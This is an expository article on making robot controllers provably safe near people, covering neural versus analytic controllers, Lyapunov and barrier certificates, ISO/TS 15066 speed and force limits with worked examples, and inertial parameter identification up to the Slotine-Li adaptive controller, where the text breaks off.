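# Neural-network controllers and analytic models with learned parameters: explainability and provable safety in robots near people

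## Two ways to build a robot controller, and what a safety proof requires

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, typically many times a second. Engineers build controllers in two main ways. The first is to write equations for how the robot moves, usually from the laws of mechanics, and derive the commands from them. Engineers choose the form of the equations and may use data to estimate numbers such as a mass or a friction coefficient. The second is to train a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, until its commands get the task done. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) puts differential equations at one end of a spectrum and deep reinforcement learning (training a network by trial, error and reward) at the other, with a large body of work in between.

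The choice of controller for a robot behind a fence depends mostly on performance. When a robot works next to people, a wrong command can injure someone, so good average behaviour is not enough to decide whether to switch it on.

### The control loop, and an arm with an unknown load

At every step the robot has a state, meaning the numbers that describe its situation, such as joint angles and speeds. The controller computes a command from the state, and physics carries the robot to its next state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as

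x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t))

where x is the state, u the command, f the dynamics and π the controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. Putting π inside f gives a single rule that takes each state to the next, the closed loop. Safety is a property of that combined rule. The same π can be harmless with an empty gripper and dangerous with a heavy box in it.

Suppose, then, that an arm picks up a box of unknown weight and carries it along a bench while a worker stands beside it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, simulated nearly this situation, minus the worker. Their arm was a Franka Panda, a common research robot with seven joints, and it held a cube whose mass and centre of mass the software did not receive. The state was 14 numbers (seven angles, seven velocities) and the command was seven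 torques, or turning forces, at intervals of 0.02 seconds. Such an arm obeys

M(q)·a + c(q, v) + g(q) = τ

Here q, v and a are the joint angles, velocities and accelerations, and τ is the torque. M(q) is the inertia, which depends on posture; c covers the forces that arise from the arm's motion; and g is the pull of gravity. The box changes all three terms. With the arm horizontal, a 2 kg box held 0.8 m out from a joint adds 2 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 16 newton-metres, to the torque that joint needs to hold still. If the controller omits this torque, the arm sags. The box's mass is not among the 14 numbers, so two arms in the same state can respond differently to the same torques.

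### The same arm under each design

The analytic approach keeps the equation and estimates the mass from data. *Mass-Adaptive Admittance Control for Robotic Manipulators* (2025) does this with a force sensor at the end of the arm and Newton's second law. The payload's mass equals the vertical force divided by the sum of the vertical acceleration and gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), minus the known mass of the gripper. If the sensor reads 24.5 newtons while the arm is motionless, the total mass is about 2.5 kg, so with a 0.5 kg gripper the box is about 2 kg. The controller then adds an upward force equal to the payload's weight. It learns only the payload's mass, which anyone can check by weighing the box.

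A neural-network controller takes in the state, perhaps with some recent history or a camera image, and outputs the seven torques. Any adjustment it makes for the load is learned from the situations that engineers included in training, and is spread over all of its weights, so no single weight represents the mass of the box. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) includes a policy of this kind that moves a Franka arm to a target using only joint torques.

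Many networks output desired joint angles, which a formula converts into torques. The network in *H2-COMPACT* (2025) does this for the legs of a humanoid that carries objects together with a person. Its training included random vertical forces of up to 15 newtons on the simulated wrists, to imitate loads of different weights.

The low-level controller beneath such a network can determine whether the robot completes its task. In *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026), a learned policy supplied the motion for a pouring task while the arm held an unknown 0.85 kg payload. With a soft low-level controller, the arm failed in all three trials and hit the table. With a stiff one, it failed in two of three. A controller that adjusted its stiffness and gravity compensation during the task succeeded in all three. Three trials per setting is very few,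 but the failures have a clear mechanical cause. The policy had learned a path, and the fixed controllers could not compensate for the extra weight.

### A learned controller is different from a learned model

Learning can enter the loop in two places, which people often confuse. A learned controller replaces π, while a learned model of the robot replaces f and issues no commands. Either can be neural or analytic. The mass estimate above is a learned parameter in an analytic model. *Neural Robot Dynamics* mainly contributes a neural model that replaces the physics simulator, and the reaching policy is a separate network trained inside that model. The policy's rewards in the neural and physics simulators differed by 0.11%.

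An analytic controller can also work without a model of the robot. The most widely used example is the PID controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a gain. An engineer or an automatic procedure tunes the gains.

Lee and colleagues trained a network that combines the two kinds of model. It outputs the arm's inertia and potential energy, and the remaining terms follow from the equation of motion. A second network condenses the last 12 steps into four numbers that adjust the first network to the current load. The predicted position of the cube was off by an average of 4.9 cm for payloads within the training range (0.1 to 2 kg) and 6.8 cm for heavier ones, up to 4 kg. For a network with the same physical structure but no way to adapt, the error rose from 7.0 to 25.8 cm. These prediction errors bear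 on how far an engineer could trust a controller built on the model, but they don't measure what that controller would do.

### Performance, explanation and proof

Engineers can measure a controller's performance by how often the arm pours successfully and how closely it follows the path. The controller's behaviour is explainable if an engineer can trace a movement back to causes that a person understands. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case allowed by stated assumptions. Three successful pours out of three, or even three thousand, are evidence of performance, but they don't prove that the arm will succeed with a box whose weight nobody has tested.

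A controller can be explainable or provably safe without being both. An engineer can explain each of a PID controller's three gains, but cannot prove anything about its safety without a model of the machine. El Mabsout notes that verification in general needs a model accurate enough to support the guarantee. The network of Lee and colleagues can be partly inspected, because its gravity term can be compared with the simulator's. For the second joint, with a 3 kg load, the typical gap between the two was 2.15 newton-metres, against 10 or more for the two rival models that have such a term. This comparison helps explain the network, but the figure is an average over tests and does not limit how large the error can be. A proof can cover even a network whose inner workings nobody understands, if it bounds the network's output.

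Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that deep networks brought robotics high performance, but also policies that are fragile, difficult to interpret and hard to analyze with traditional formal methods.

### Four proof concepts in one variable

Let e be the distance between the arm's hand and its target along one line, and suppose the closed loop multiplies e by 0.8 at each step. An error of 10 cm falls to 8 cm after one step, 6.4 cm after two, and about 1.1 cm after ten.

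A **Lyapunov function** is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. Here V = e² works, because each step multiplies it by 0.8², or 0.64, so the error must shrink toward zero. The idea comes from mechanics. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) starts from a pendulum with friction, whose energy changes at the rate −b times the square of its speed, where b is the friction coefficient. The energy can never rise, which is enough to prove that the pendulum comes to rest (with a short extra argument for the instants when it stands still at the top of a swing). The method is attractive because it doesn't require solving for the motion.

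**Region of attraction.** Few real loops shrink every error. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system is sure to reach its target. Tedrake's example has the rate of change −x + x³. Stepped forward in time increments of 0.2, it becomes

e(next) = 0.8e + 0.2e³

which is the earlier loop plus a term that pushes outward. Measure e in units of 10 cm. From 0.9 the error falls to 0.87 and keeps falling; from 1.1 it grows to 1.15 and runs away. The region of attraction lies between −1 and 1. Now let an uncertain coefficient α, anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5, multiply the cubic term. The error shrinks only while e² is below 1/α, so the region that is safe for every α reaches only to √(2/3), about 0.82. An arm with an unknown payload is in the same position: the less its engineers know about the load, the smaller the set of starting states they can vouch for.

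The **reachable set** is the set of all states the system could be in at a given time, given bounds on its start, inputs and disturbances. In the simple loop from earlier, suppose the hand starts within 10 cm of the target and a disturbance can shift it by up to 1 cm per step. The error is then at most 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 cm after one step, 8.2 cm after two and about 7.6 cm after three, and the bound keeps shrinking towards 5 cm but no further. The Lyapunov argument that the error reaches zero no longer holds, but this bound may be enough for safety. When the loop includes a neural network, the exact set generally can't be computed, so software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. The excess accumulates from step to step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery controller, notes in its review of the field that such tools therefore cover only a finite stretch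 of time.

**Barrier function.** A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe states, and a limit on how fast it may fall keeps the system among them. In the version for discrete steps in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now)

for some η between 0 and 1. Say the hand must stay at least 0.5 m from a worker who stands still. Then h is the gap minus 0.5 m. With η = 0.2 and steps of 0.2 seconds, a hand 1.5 m away may approach at no more than 1 m/s, at 1 m away the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h may rise freely, and the hand need not settle anywhere. "Safe" has a narrow meaning here, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states as a definition: a system that starts in the chosen set never leaves it. Whether half a metre is the right distance is a separate matter, and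 it depends on how much force a human body can take.

Once somebody has shown that a Lyapunov or barrier function meets its conditions for a given controller, the function counts as a certificate.

### Every proof concerns a model

All four calculations assumed a rule for the next state, and no arm follows such a rule exactly. If a box is heavier than the engineers allowed for and drags the hand by 2 cm per step instead of the assumed 1 cm, the band settles at 10 cm, twice the proven figure, even though the proof's reasoning is correct.

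In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express a guarantee as an implication: if the model has a property, and the assumptions hold for the real system in its surroundings, then the real system has that property. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Of the labels they assigned to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Assumptions about neural networks were rare, even for systems that contained one. Many safety results held only when the system started in particular states.

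Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were also uncommon, though this must be partly because the survey left out research on human interaction. Such assumptions are unavoidable for the arm at the bench. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes a person in physical contact with a robot as a dynamic and uncertain part of the control loop. The worker therefore belongs in f. The barrier example above avoided this difficulty by assuming that the worker stood still.

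### The case against neural controllers near people, and the reply

*Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is a roadmap by eleven roboticists, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It says of robots in safety-critical settings, including close interaction with humans, that "no regulatory agency would approve their use unless their behavior can be predicted". It adds that performance guarantees must be met and failures explained and corrected, and that this is not currently feasible with model-free deep learning, meaning networks trained without an explicit model of the robot. It recommends building prior knowledge of the robot's dynamics into learning and combining it with control methods that come with proofs.

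The claim combines a forecast about regulators with a technical judgement about neural networks. The roadmap argues for the forecast but cites no regulator's decision. It bases the technical judgement on an analogy with the hallucinations of language models, which is loose for a small network that outputs seven torques.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) acknowledge that learned policies do not inherently provide guarantees, so they train a controller and its certificate together. The tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues shows how software can check Lyapunov and barrier conditions over a whole region of states for a system controlled by a neural network. *Vancomycert* describes a method in which engineers first prove from equations which commands are safe in which states, then show that the network issues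 only those commands. Any network that passes inherits the guarantee for unlimited time. The method was demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance. A safety shield checks commands while the robot runs and lets one through only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards.

So "cannot be guaranteed" is too strong a claim about all networks, though it is much closer to the truth for large ones. Manganaris and colleagues found that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of simple types, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which those tools often cannot analyse. Verification is less useful for explaining a robot's behaviour. A verified bound can establish that the robot's hand will never come within half a metre of the worker, but an investigator cannot use it to learn why the hand swung left.

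Both replies still require equations. A verifier needs equations for f to bound f(x, π(x)), and proving which commands are safe requires them too. For the arm at the bench, someone still has to specify a range for the weight of the box and a limit on how fast the worker can move.

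## Converting human injury limits into robot speed limits

To prove that the arm at the bench is safe, engineers first have to state what it must never do. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) defines a condition that must hold at every moment for every link of the robot and every part of the body. Either the spaces the two could occupy don't overlap, or the link has too little kinetic energy to be likely to injure that body part.

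Industry already has a safety mode for each half of the condition. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, as long as force, pressure or energy stays below injury limits.

### The 2025 standard

The rules for both modes come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually cited as ISO/TS 15066, gives contact limits for each region of the body and notes that ISO expected the values to evolve. In February 2025, most of that document's requirements moved into *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers the integration of industrial robots into workplaces. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the limits, reports that the contact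 values went into Annex M of the new edition unchanged. Annex M is informative, meaning guidance, while Annex L, on separation distance, is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply Annex L.

The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can now validate only a whole application as collaborative, which includes the robot, its tool, workpiece, program and supporting equipment. An example from 2016 in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* shows why. A robot too weak to hurt anyone still needs a guard if it is handling a knife. The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover household, healthcare or service robots.

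### Separation distance

Suppose the arm's hand moves toward the worker at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Sensors and software need 0.1 seconds before braking starts. The worker walks toward the hand at 1.6 m/s, the top speed that Thumm and colleagues give as an example for every body part. Three distances then add up:

- During the delay, the hand travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- While braking, it travels 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.10 m, which takes 1/5 = 0.2 seconds.
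- The worker walks for the whole 0.3 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m.

The robot must therefore start to react when the gap is 0.68 m. In symbols, with robot speed v, braking rate a, delay T and human speed w, the distance is

S = v·T + v²/(2a) + w·(T + v/a)

Any error in the worker's measured position adds to S. Halving the robot's speed reduces S to about 0.40 m. At the original speed, if a heavier box than expected halves the braking rate, S rises to 1.10 m, mostly because the worker has more time to walk toward the robot before it stops.

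The worker's movement accounts for 70% of the 0.68 m, so the distance depends heavily on the assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, and people can move faster. Someone who lunged at 2.5 m/s from 0.68 m away would meet the robot's hand after about 0.2 seconds, while it was still moving at 0.5 m/s.

### Contact speed

The force of a collision is what hurts a person, but a controller has to set the robot's speed before contact. ISO relates force to speed with a simple collision model that has one mass for the robot, another for the body part, and a spring of stiffness k for the flesh between them.

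Let a robot of mass M hit a resting forearm of mass h at speed v. The flesh compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the forearm away until both move at the same speed. At that instant the compression is greatest, and so is the force. Total momentum hasn't changed, so the common speed is M·v/(M + h). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that instant from the kinetic energy at the start gives

½·M·v² − ½·M²·v²/(M + h) = ½·m·v², where m = M·h/(M + h)

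The quantity m is the reduced mass of the pair. The missing energy has gone into the flesh, and a spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches F:

v = F/√(k·m)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's values for the body. The forearm has a force limit of 160 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 N/m and a mass of 2 kg. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but according to Zanella and colleagues, ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. The 160-newton limit applies to sustained squeezing. For brief impacts, ISO doubles the limit everywhere except on the face, skull and forehead, so the forearm's limit becomes 320 newtons.

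With a robot mass of 4 kg, the reduced mass is 4 × 2/6 = 1.33 kg and the speed limit is 320/√(40,000 × 1.33), or about 1.39 m/s. The flesh compresses by 8 mm and absorbs 1.28 joules, a third of the robot's kinetic energy. If the forearm is trapped against the bench, it can't recoil and acts like an infinitely heavy body, so the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 4 kg. The flesh then has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, and the limit drops to 320/√(40,000 × 4) = 0.8 m/s.

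ISO's approximation for the robot's mass adds the payload in full, so the box of unknown weight enters the calculation too:

| Forearm | Force limit | Empty gripper (4 kg) | With a 2 kg box (6 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil | 320 N | 1.39 m/s | 1.31 m/s |
| Trapped, limit for brief contact | 320 N | 0.80 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| Trapped, limit for sustained contact | 160 N | 0.40 m/s | 0.33 m/s |

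The box changes the speed limit for a free forearm only slightly, because the reduced mass is always at least half the lighter of the two masses and less than all of it. For any robot heavier than 2 kg, the limit for a free forearm here is therefore between 1.13 and 1.60 m/s. Zanella and colleagues derive the same speed formula but give 1.13 m/s as the upper bound, which the worked example exceeds.

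*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls ISO's speed limit severely conservative, partly because real collisions fall between a perfect bounce and no bounce. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing is irrelevant, and the derivation supports them because it ends at peak force, before any rebound. In the example, the force peaks about 9 milliseconds after first contact. Thumm and colleagues point out that robots that stop on detecting contact react too slowly to reduce this first peak much, so their speed must be low enough before contact.

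The speed v is the closing speed, so if the worker's forearm swings toward the robot at 1 m/s, the robot can move toward it at only 0.39 m/s. If the forearm swings at 1.6 m/s, the impact would exceed the limit even if the robot were standing still. No controller can prevent that, so a provable requirement has to constrain the robot's own motion. Thumm and colleagues do this by limiting the robot's kinetic energy.

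### Where the force limits come from

Muttray, Melia and colleagues ran the largest experiment behind the limits at the University of Mainz, reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014). A machine pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults with steadily rising force until each person felt pain. The team tested 29 body points, which the *Pain threshold map* from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the study's funder, assigns to 15 regions. Thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the index finger the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 or less and another tenth only at 102 or more. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises, and the team concluded that staying below the pain threshold protects healthy people from clamping injuries. They cautioned that this doesn't readily carry over to people who are ill.

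The Mainz team measured only slow squeezing, so the doubling for brief impacts must come from other evidence. The study can't be the whole source of the force limits either, because ISO allows 140 newtons on the hand and fingers, well above the force at which most volunteers felt pain at the fingertip. These forces are not fully comparable, since the probe was small and the same force hurts less when spread over a palm. ISO has separate pressure limits for that reason. Still, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, because they are based on unverified data from a literature survey. In a later project, which DGUV summarises, researchers swung a pendulum at volunteers with increasing energy until they felt slight pain. The results, combined with the earlier data, gave limits for 21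 body parts.

### The mass a robot presents

The formula uses the robot's reflected mass, which is the effective mass at the contact point in a given posture and direction. Because the arm is fixed at its base, this can differ from its actual mass. For example, if a uniform 9 kg rod swings about one end, a sideways push at the tip meets the same resistance as a free 3 kg mass, while a push at the midpoint meets that of a 12 kg mass. ISO approximates the reflected mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, which gives 4.5 kg at both points. The resulting speed limit is too cautious for contact at the tip and much too lenient for contact at the midpoint.

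For an arm with several joints, the reflected mass in direction u follows from

1/M = uᵀ·J(q)·I(q)⁻¹·J(q)ᵀ·u

where q stands for the joint angles, I(q) is the inertia matrix from the arm's equation of motion, and J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Someone therefore has to know the inertia matrix accurately, and an unknown box changes it.

The choice of mass affects how fast the robot may move. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits across the workspace of a Franka Panda, the seven-joint arm from the bench example, without a payload. For a forearm free to recoil, the average limit was 1.69 m/s with the reflected mass and 1.32 m/s with ISO's approximation. It fell to 0.34 m/s if the engineer also assumed that the forearm might be trapped and applied the limit for sustained contact. A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to assume the face.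 In that case ISO's mass gives 0.15 m/s for a free head and 0.10 m/s for a trapped one, so sensing the person well can allow the robot to move about ten times faster.

### How well the limits hold up

The speed formula is an analytic model with measured parameters. People chose its form, two masses and a spring, and took values for it from experiments on human bodies. It is easy to explain because an engineer can identify exactly which term made the robot slow down, but only measurements can show whether it predicts real forces.

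Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, drove four commercial arms into a force gauge that simulated a trapped hand. They used the speeds at which the formula predicts 280 newtons, ISO's limit for a brief impact on the hand. The measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. For the Franka arm, they also tried replacing ISO's mass of 5.5 kg with the reflected mass of 2.9 kg, which raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s. The forces at the two test positions then reached 347 and 413 newtons. The more accurate mass made the prediction worse, presumably because ISO's overestimate had offset other errors. In tests that simulated a person's back, the formula was conservative, predicting 420 newtons when the gauge recorded 147 to 311.

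So even if engineers prove that a neural network never moves the hand faster than 0.8 m/s, showing that the force on a trapped forearm stays below 320 newtons still depends on a collision model that was wrong by about half in the worst of the hand tests.

It is also unclear which force limit applies to a trapped body part. Kirschner and colleagues found that ISO/TS 15066 gives two definitions of sustained contact. One includes any contact with a trapped body part, while the other also requires the force to last. A robot that pins a forearm and springs back immediately meets only the first definition, so an engineer could defend a speed limit of either 0.8 or 0.4 m/s. Thumm and colleagues, who worked from the 2024 final draft of the new standard, divide each contact at half a second. On that reading, 0.8 m/s is acceptable only if the robot releases the arm within that time.

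Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured 934 downward impacts with two robot arms, one of which bounced off the gauge while the other kept pressing. The force at a given speed could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, which a model with a single robot mass can't reproduce. The team instead fitted an equation with nine coefficients to measurements at 27 combinations of distance, height and speed. On the remaining combinations, the equation underestimated the force by at most 3.6% for one arm and 9.3% for the other, so they suggest adding 10% to its predictions. That margin is reasonable given the tests, but it isn't a proven bound, and the researchers don't expect the results to transfer to other robots or directions of impact.

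The final draft also has a simpler rule for a reduced-speed mode, which counts any contact as safe while the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed. ISO's own values for the face support this objection. They are a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. With these values in the speed formula, any robot with a reflected mass above about 1.1 kg exceeds the limit at 0.25 m/s, even if the head is free to move back.

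No rule based on speed or force alone accounts for how sharp a tool is. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so where the pressure limit is the stricter one, halving the area halves the permitted speed. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which sharp or edged tools damaged trapped skin at loads within ISO's limits. When the body part could move freely, critical skin injuries began only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and tells engineers to avoid sharp contact.

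For trapped body parts, Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring the forces on the actual robot instead of calculating them. They estimate that measuring three contact points for two body parts takes about five hours, and the measurements have to be repeated whenever the robot cell changes.

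## Physical models with learned parameters, from identification to adaptive control

Engineers can estimate the masses and inertias of an arm and its payload from the arm's torques and movements, either in a calibration run or continuously while the arm works. Both methods depend on an algebraic property of the equation of motion.

### Torque as a weighted sum of the unknowns

Ten numbers determine how a rigid body responds to forces: its mass, three first moments (the mass times each coordinate of its centre) and six numbers for its rotational inertia. The equation of motion is a tangle of sines and cosines in the joint angles, but these inertial parameters enter it only as multipliers. Engineers can therefore rewrite it as

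τ = Y(q, v, a)·θ

where θ lists the inertial parameters of all the links, and Y is a matrix that software computes from the measured angles, velocities and accelerations. Robotics papers often write π instead of θ, which would clash with the symbol for the controller.

Suppose a single joint with a horizontal axis holds a small payload level with the axis and 0.5 m from it. If we treat the payload as a point and ignore the arm's own weight, the holding torque is mass × 9.81 × 0.5, so Y is 4.905 and θ is the mass. A torque reading of 14.7 newton-metres gives a mass of 14.7/4.905, or 3.0 kg. If the reading includes 1 newton-metre of friction that the model omits, the estimate shifts by 0.2 kg.

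With many readings, engineers use least squares, which picks the θ that minimises the sum of the squared differences between Y·θ and the measured torque. Suppose the arm passes slowly through the level position, once going up and once going down. Friction opposes the motion, so the motor supplies 15.7 newton-metres on the way up and 13.7 on the way down. Fitting the mass alone gives 3.0 kg, because the friction errors in the two readings cancel. If an engineer adds friction to θ as a second unknown, with +1 or −1 in Y for the direction of travel, the two readings give both the mass and the 1 newton-metre of friction. Friction that grows in proportion to speed can be added in the same way.

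Wensing, Kim and Slotine (2017), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification*, fitted a physically consistent model to one leg of the MIT Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot. The model had 60 inertial parameters for three links and three motor rotors, plus two friction coefficients per joint. Fitting it to 10,000 samples took 1.67 seconds on a 2011 laptop. On the next 10,000 samples, the typical torque error was 1.16 to 1.69 newton-metres, depending on the joint. That is about as large as the constant part of the friction, which they estimated at 0.95 to 3.12 newton-metres. The prediction was notably poor at one moment when a joint stood still, because the direction of friction is then unpredictable.

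### Motions that reveal the parameters

Now suppose that the payload's distance from the axis is unknown too. The torque on the joint is

τ = I·a + 9.81·cos(q)·h

where q is the angle above horizontal, h is the mass times the distance, and I is the mass times the distance squared. While the arm holds still, a is zero and the reading depends only on h. A torque of 14.7 newton-metres gives h = 1.5, which fits 3 kg at 0.5 m and also 2 kg at 0.75 m. The inertia I is 0.75 kg·m² in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so accelerating at 2 rad/s² adds 1.5 or 2.25 newton-metres and tells them apart. Engineers call a movement exciting if it varies enough for every unknown to have a distinct effect on the torque.

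Some parameters can't be separated however the arm moves. A real box's size adds to I, so a bulky 3 kg box centred at 0.5 m can produce the same torques on this joint as a compact 2 kg weight at 0.75 m. Only h and I can be identified here, not the mass, unless a force sensor at the wrist weighs the box directly. The links of a full arm have similar dependencies, especially near the base, where a link can turn about only one axis.

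*Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) models a seven-joint arm with 98 unknowns per arm: 70 inertial parameters, seven rotor inertias, 14 friction coefficients and seven constant offsets. According to the paper, fitting them all at once generally cannot recover a unique set of values, so the data came from 18 separate motions. Seven were sweeps of one joint at constant speed, which isolate friction because nothing accelerates. Ten were oscillations of single joints at different frequencies and postures, and the last moved all seven joints together. The fit also kept each link's mass within 50% of its design value. The resulting model is usable, but the paper doesn't claim to have found the true properties of each link.

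Safety limits make parameters harder to identify on robots near people. Nadeau, Giamou and Kelly (2022), in *Fast Object Inertial Parameter Identification for Collaborative Robots*, point out that these limits keep accelerations small, so sensor noise can swamp the signal. From data on people handling everyday objects, they calculated that gravitational forces are about five times as large as the other forces. The mean acceleration in those data was 1.45 m/s², or 2.9 rad/s² for a payload at 0.5 m. At that acceleration, a torque error of 1 newton-metre shifts the estimate of the moment of inertia I by 0.34 kg·m², or 46% of the true value of 0.75 kg·m², but shifts the mass estimate by only 7%.

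Nadeau and colleagues address this by using the object's shape, which a camera can supply. They fill the shape with point masses and estimate each mass, relying mainly on gravity when the arm moves slowly and on the full equations when it moves faster. The method outperformed three others in conditions typical of collaborative robots. Gravity alone can't determine the full rotational inertia, so at low speed the result depends on accurate shape information.

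### Estimates that no real body could have

Least squares places no physical constraints on θ, so noisy data can produce values that no solid object could have. Leaving friction out of the model can have the same effect. Suppose the joint is moving upward and braking at 1 rad/s², and the engineer has subtracted gravity but not the 1 newton-metre of friction. The inertia contributes −0.75 newton-metres and the friction +1, which leaves a torque of +0.25 newton-metres. Dividing by the acceleration of −1 rad/s² gives a negative inertia of −0.25 kg·m².

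A stability proof that uses this estimate fails. Many such proofs build their Lyapunov function around the kinetic energy, ½·I·v². That function must be positive everywhere except at the target, but with I = −0.25 the kinetic energy is negative whenever the arm moves. The model also predicts that an upward push will accelerate the arm downward, so a controller that computes its torque from the model will push the wrong way. For an arm with several joints, the inertia matrix M(q) must be positive definite, meaning that every motion has positive kinetic energy. Traversaro, Brossette and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Fully Physical Consistent Inertial Parameters using Optimization on Manifolds*, call this a key assumption in proving that model-based controllers are stable.

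Positive masses and positive rotational inertias are enough to make M(q) positive definite, but they still allow physically impossible bodies. For example, no body can have rotational inertias of 1, 1 and 3 kg·m² about its three principal axes. Each inertia is a sum, over the body's mass, of squared distances along the other two axes, so none can exceed the sum of the other two. These values would require the mass-weighted sum of squared distances along the third axis to be −0.5 kg·m².

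Physical consistency is the condition that the learned masses and inertias could belong to a real solid body. Along a single line, it involves three sums over the body's mass: the mass m, the first moment h (mass times position) and the second moment p (mass times position squared). They form the matrix

[ p  h ]
[ h  m ]

which is positive definite exactly when m is positive and p·m is greater than h². The difference p·m − h² measures how far the mass spreads around its centre. For a 3 kg point at 0.5 m, p is 0.75 and the difference is 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, since a point has no spread. If noise lowers p to 0.70, the difference becomes −0.15, which no object can have. A compact payload is always close to this boundary, so small errors can push its estimate across.

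In three dimensions, p becomes a 3×3 block and h a column of three numbers, giving the 4×4 pseudo-inertia matrix. Wensing and colleagues proved that a set of parameters is physically consistent if and only if this matrix is positive definite. Because its entries are linear in θ, adding this condition to least squares keeps the problem convex, so a solver is guaranteed to find the best consistent estimate. They could also require the mass to lie inside an ellipsoid drawn around the link. On the Cheetah leg, tighter constraints gave lower errors on new data, especially with few samples.

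Traversaro and colleagues had earlier enforced the same condition by searching only among physically possible bodies, without a guarantee of finding the best one. Every intermediate result is valid, so a robot short of time can stop the search early. *PRIME* (2026), a method for legged and humanoid robots, likewise describes each link with parameters that always correspond to a physically possible body. With any of these methods, an estimate can be physically possible and still wrong, such as 5 kg for a box that weighs 3 kg.

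### The Slotine-Li controller, line by line

An adaptive controller updates the parameters while the arm works, so it can account for a box that arrives after the calibration run. The classic design for robot arms is Slotine and Li's 1987 controller. *Cooperative Adaptive Control for Cloud-Based Robotics* (Wensing and Slotine, 2017) restates it compactly. The controller makes the joint angles q follow a desired path q_d, with velocity v_d and acceleration a_d.

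The first line defines a sliding variable s from the tracking error e = q − q_d:

s = (v − v_d) + λ·e

While s is zero, the error e decays exponentially at rate λ, so the controller can control both position and velocity by driving s to zero. Equivalently, s = v − v_r, where v_r = v_d − λ·e is a reference velocity that steers the arm back to its path. The rate of change of v_r is the reference acceleration, a_r = a_d − λ·(v − v_d).

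The second line is the control law. A hat marks anything that the controller computes from its current estimates:

τ = M̂·a_r + Ĉ·v_r + ĝ − K·s = Y·θ̂ − K·s

Here C·v_r replaces the motion-dependent forces c of the original equation, and K is a positive gain. The first three terms supply the torque that the estimated arm would need, and −K·s opposes the remaining error. Y now contains a_r instead of the measured acceleration, which is useful because robots usually obtain acceleration by differentiating noisy position readings.

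The third line is the update law, with an adaptation gain P:

rate of change of θ̂ = −P·Yᵀ·s

For example, if the joint holds a 3 kg payload level at a horizontal distance of 0.5 m while the controller assumes 2 kg, the torque is 4.9 newton-metres too low. With λ = 5, K = 20 and no adaptation, the joint would sag by 4.9/(20 × 5) = 0.049 rad, or about 2.5 cm at the payload. The sag makes s negative, so the update law raises the mass estimate until the sag is gone.

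The proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds the energy of the tracking error to a penalty for wrong parameters:

V = ½·sᵀ·M·s + ½·θ̃ᵀ·P⁻¹·θ̃, where θ̃ = θ̂ − θ

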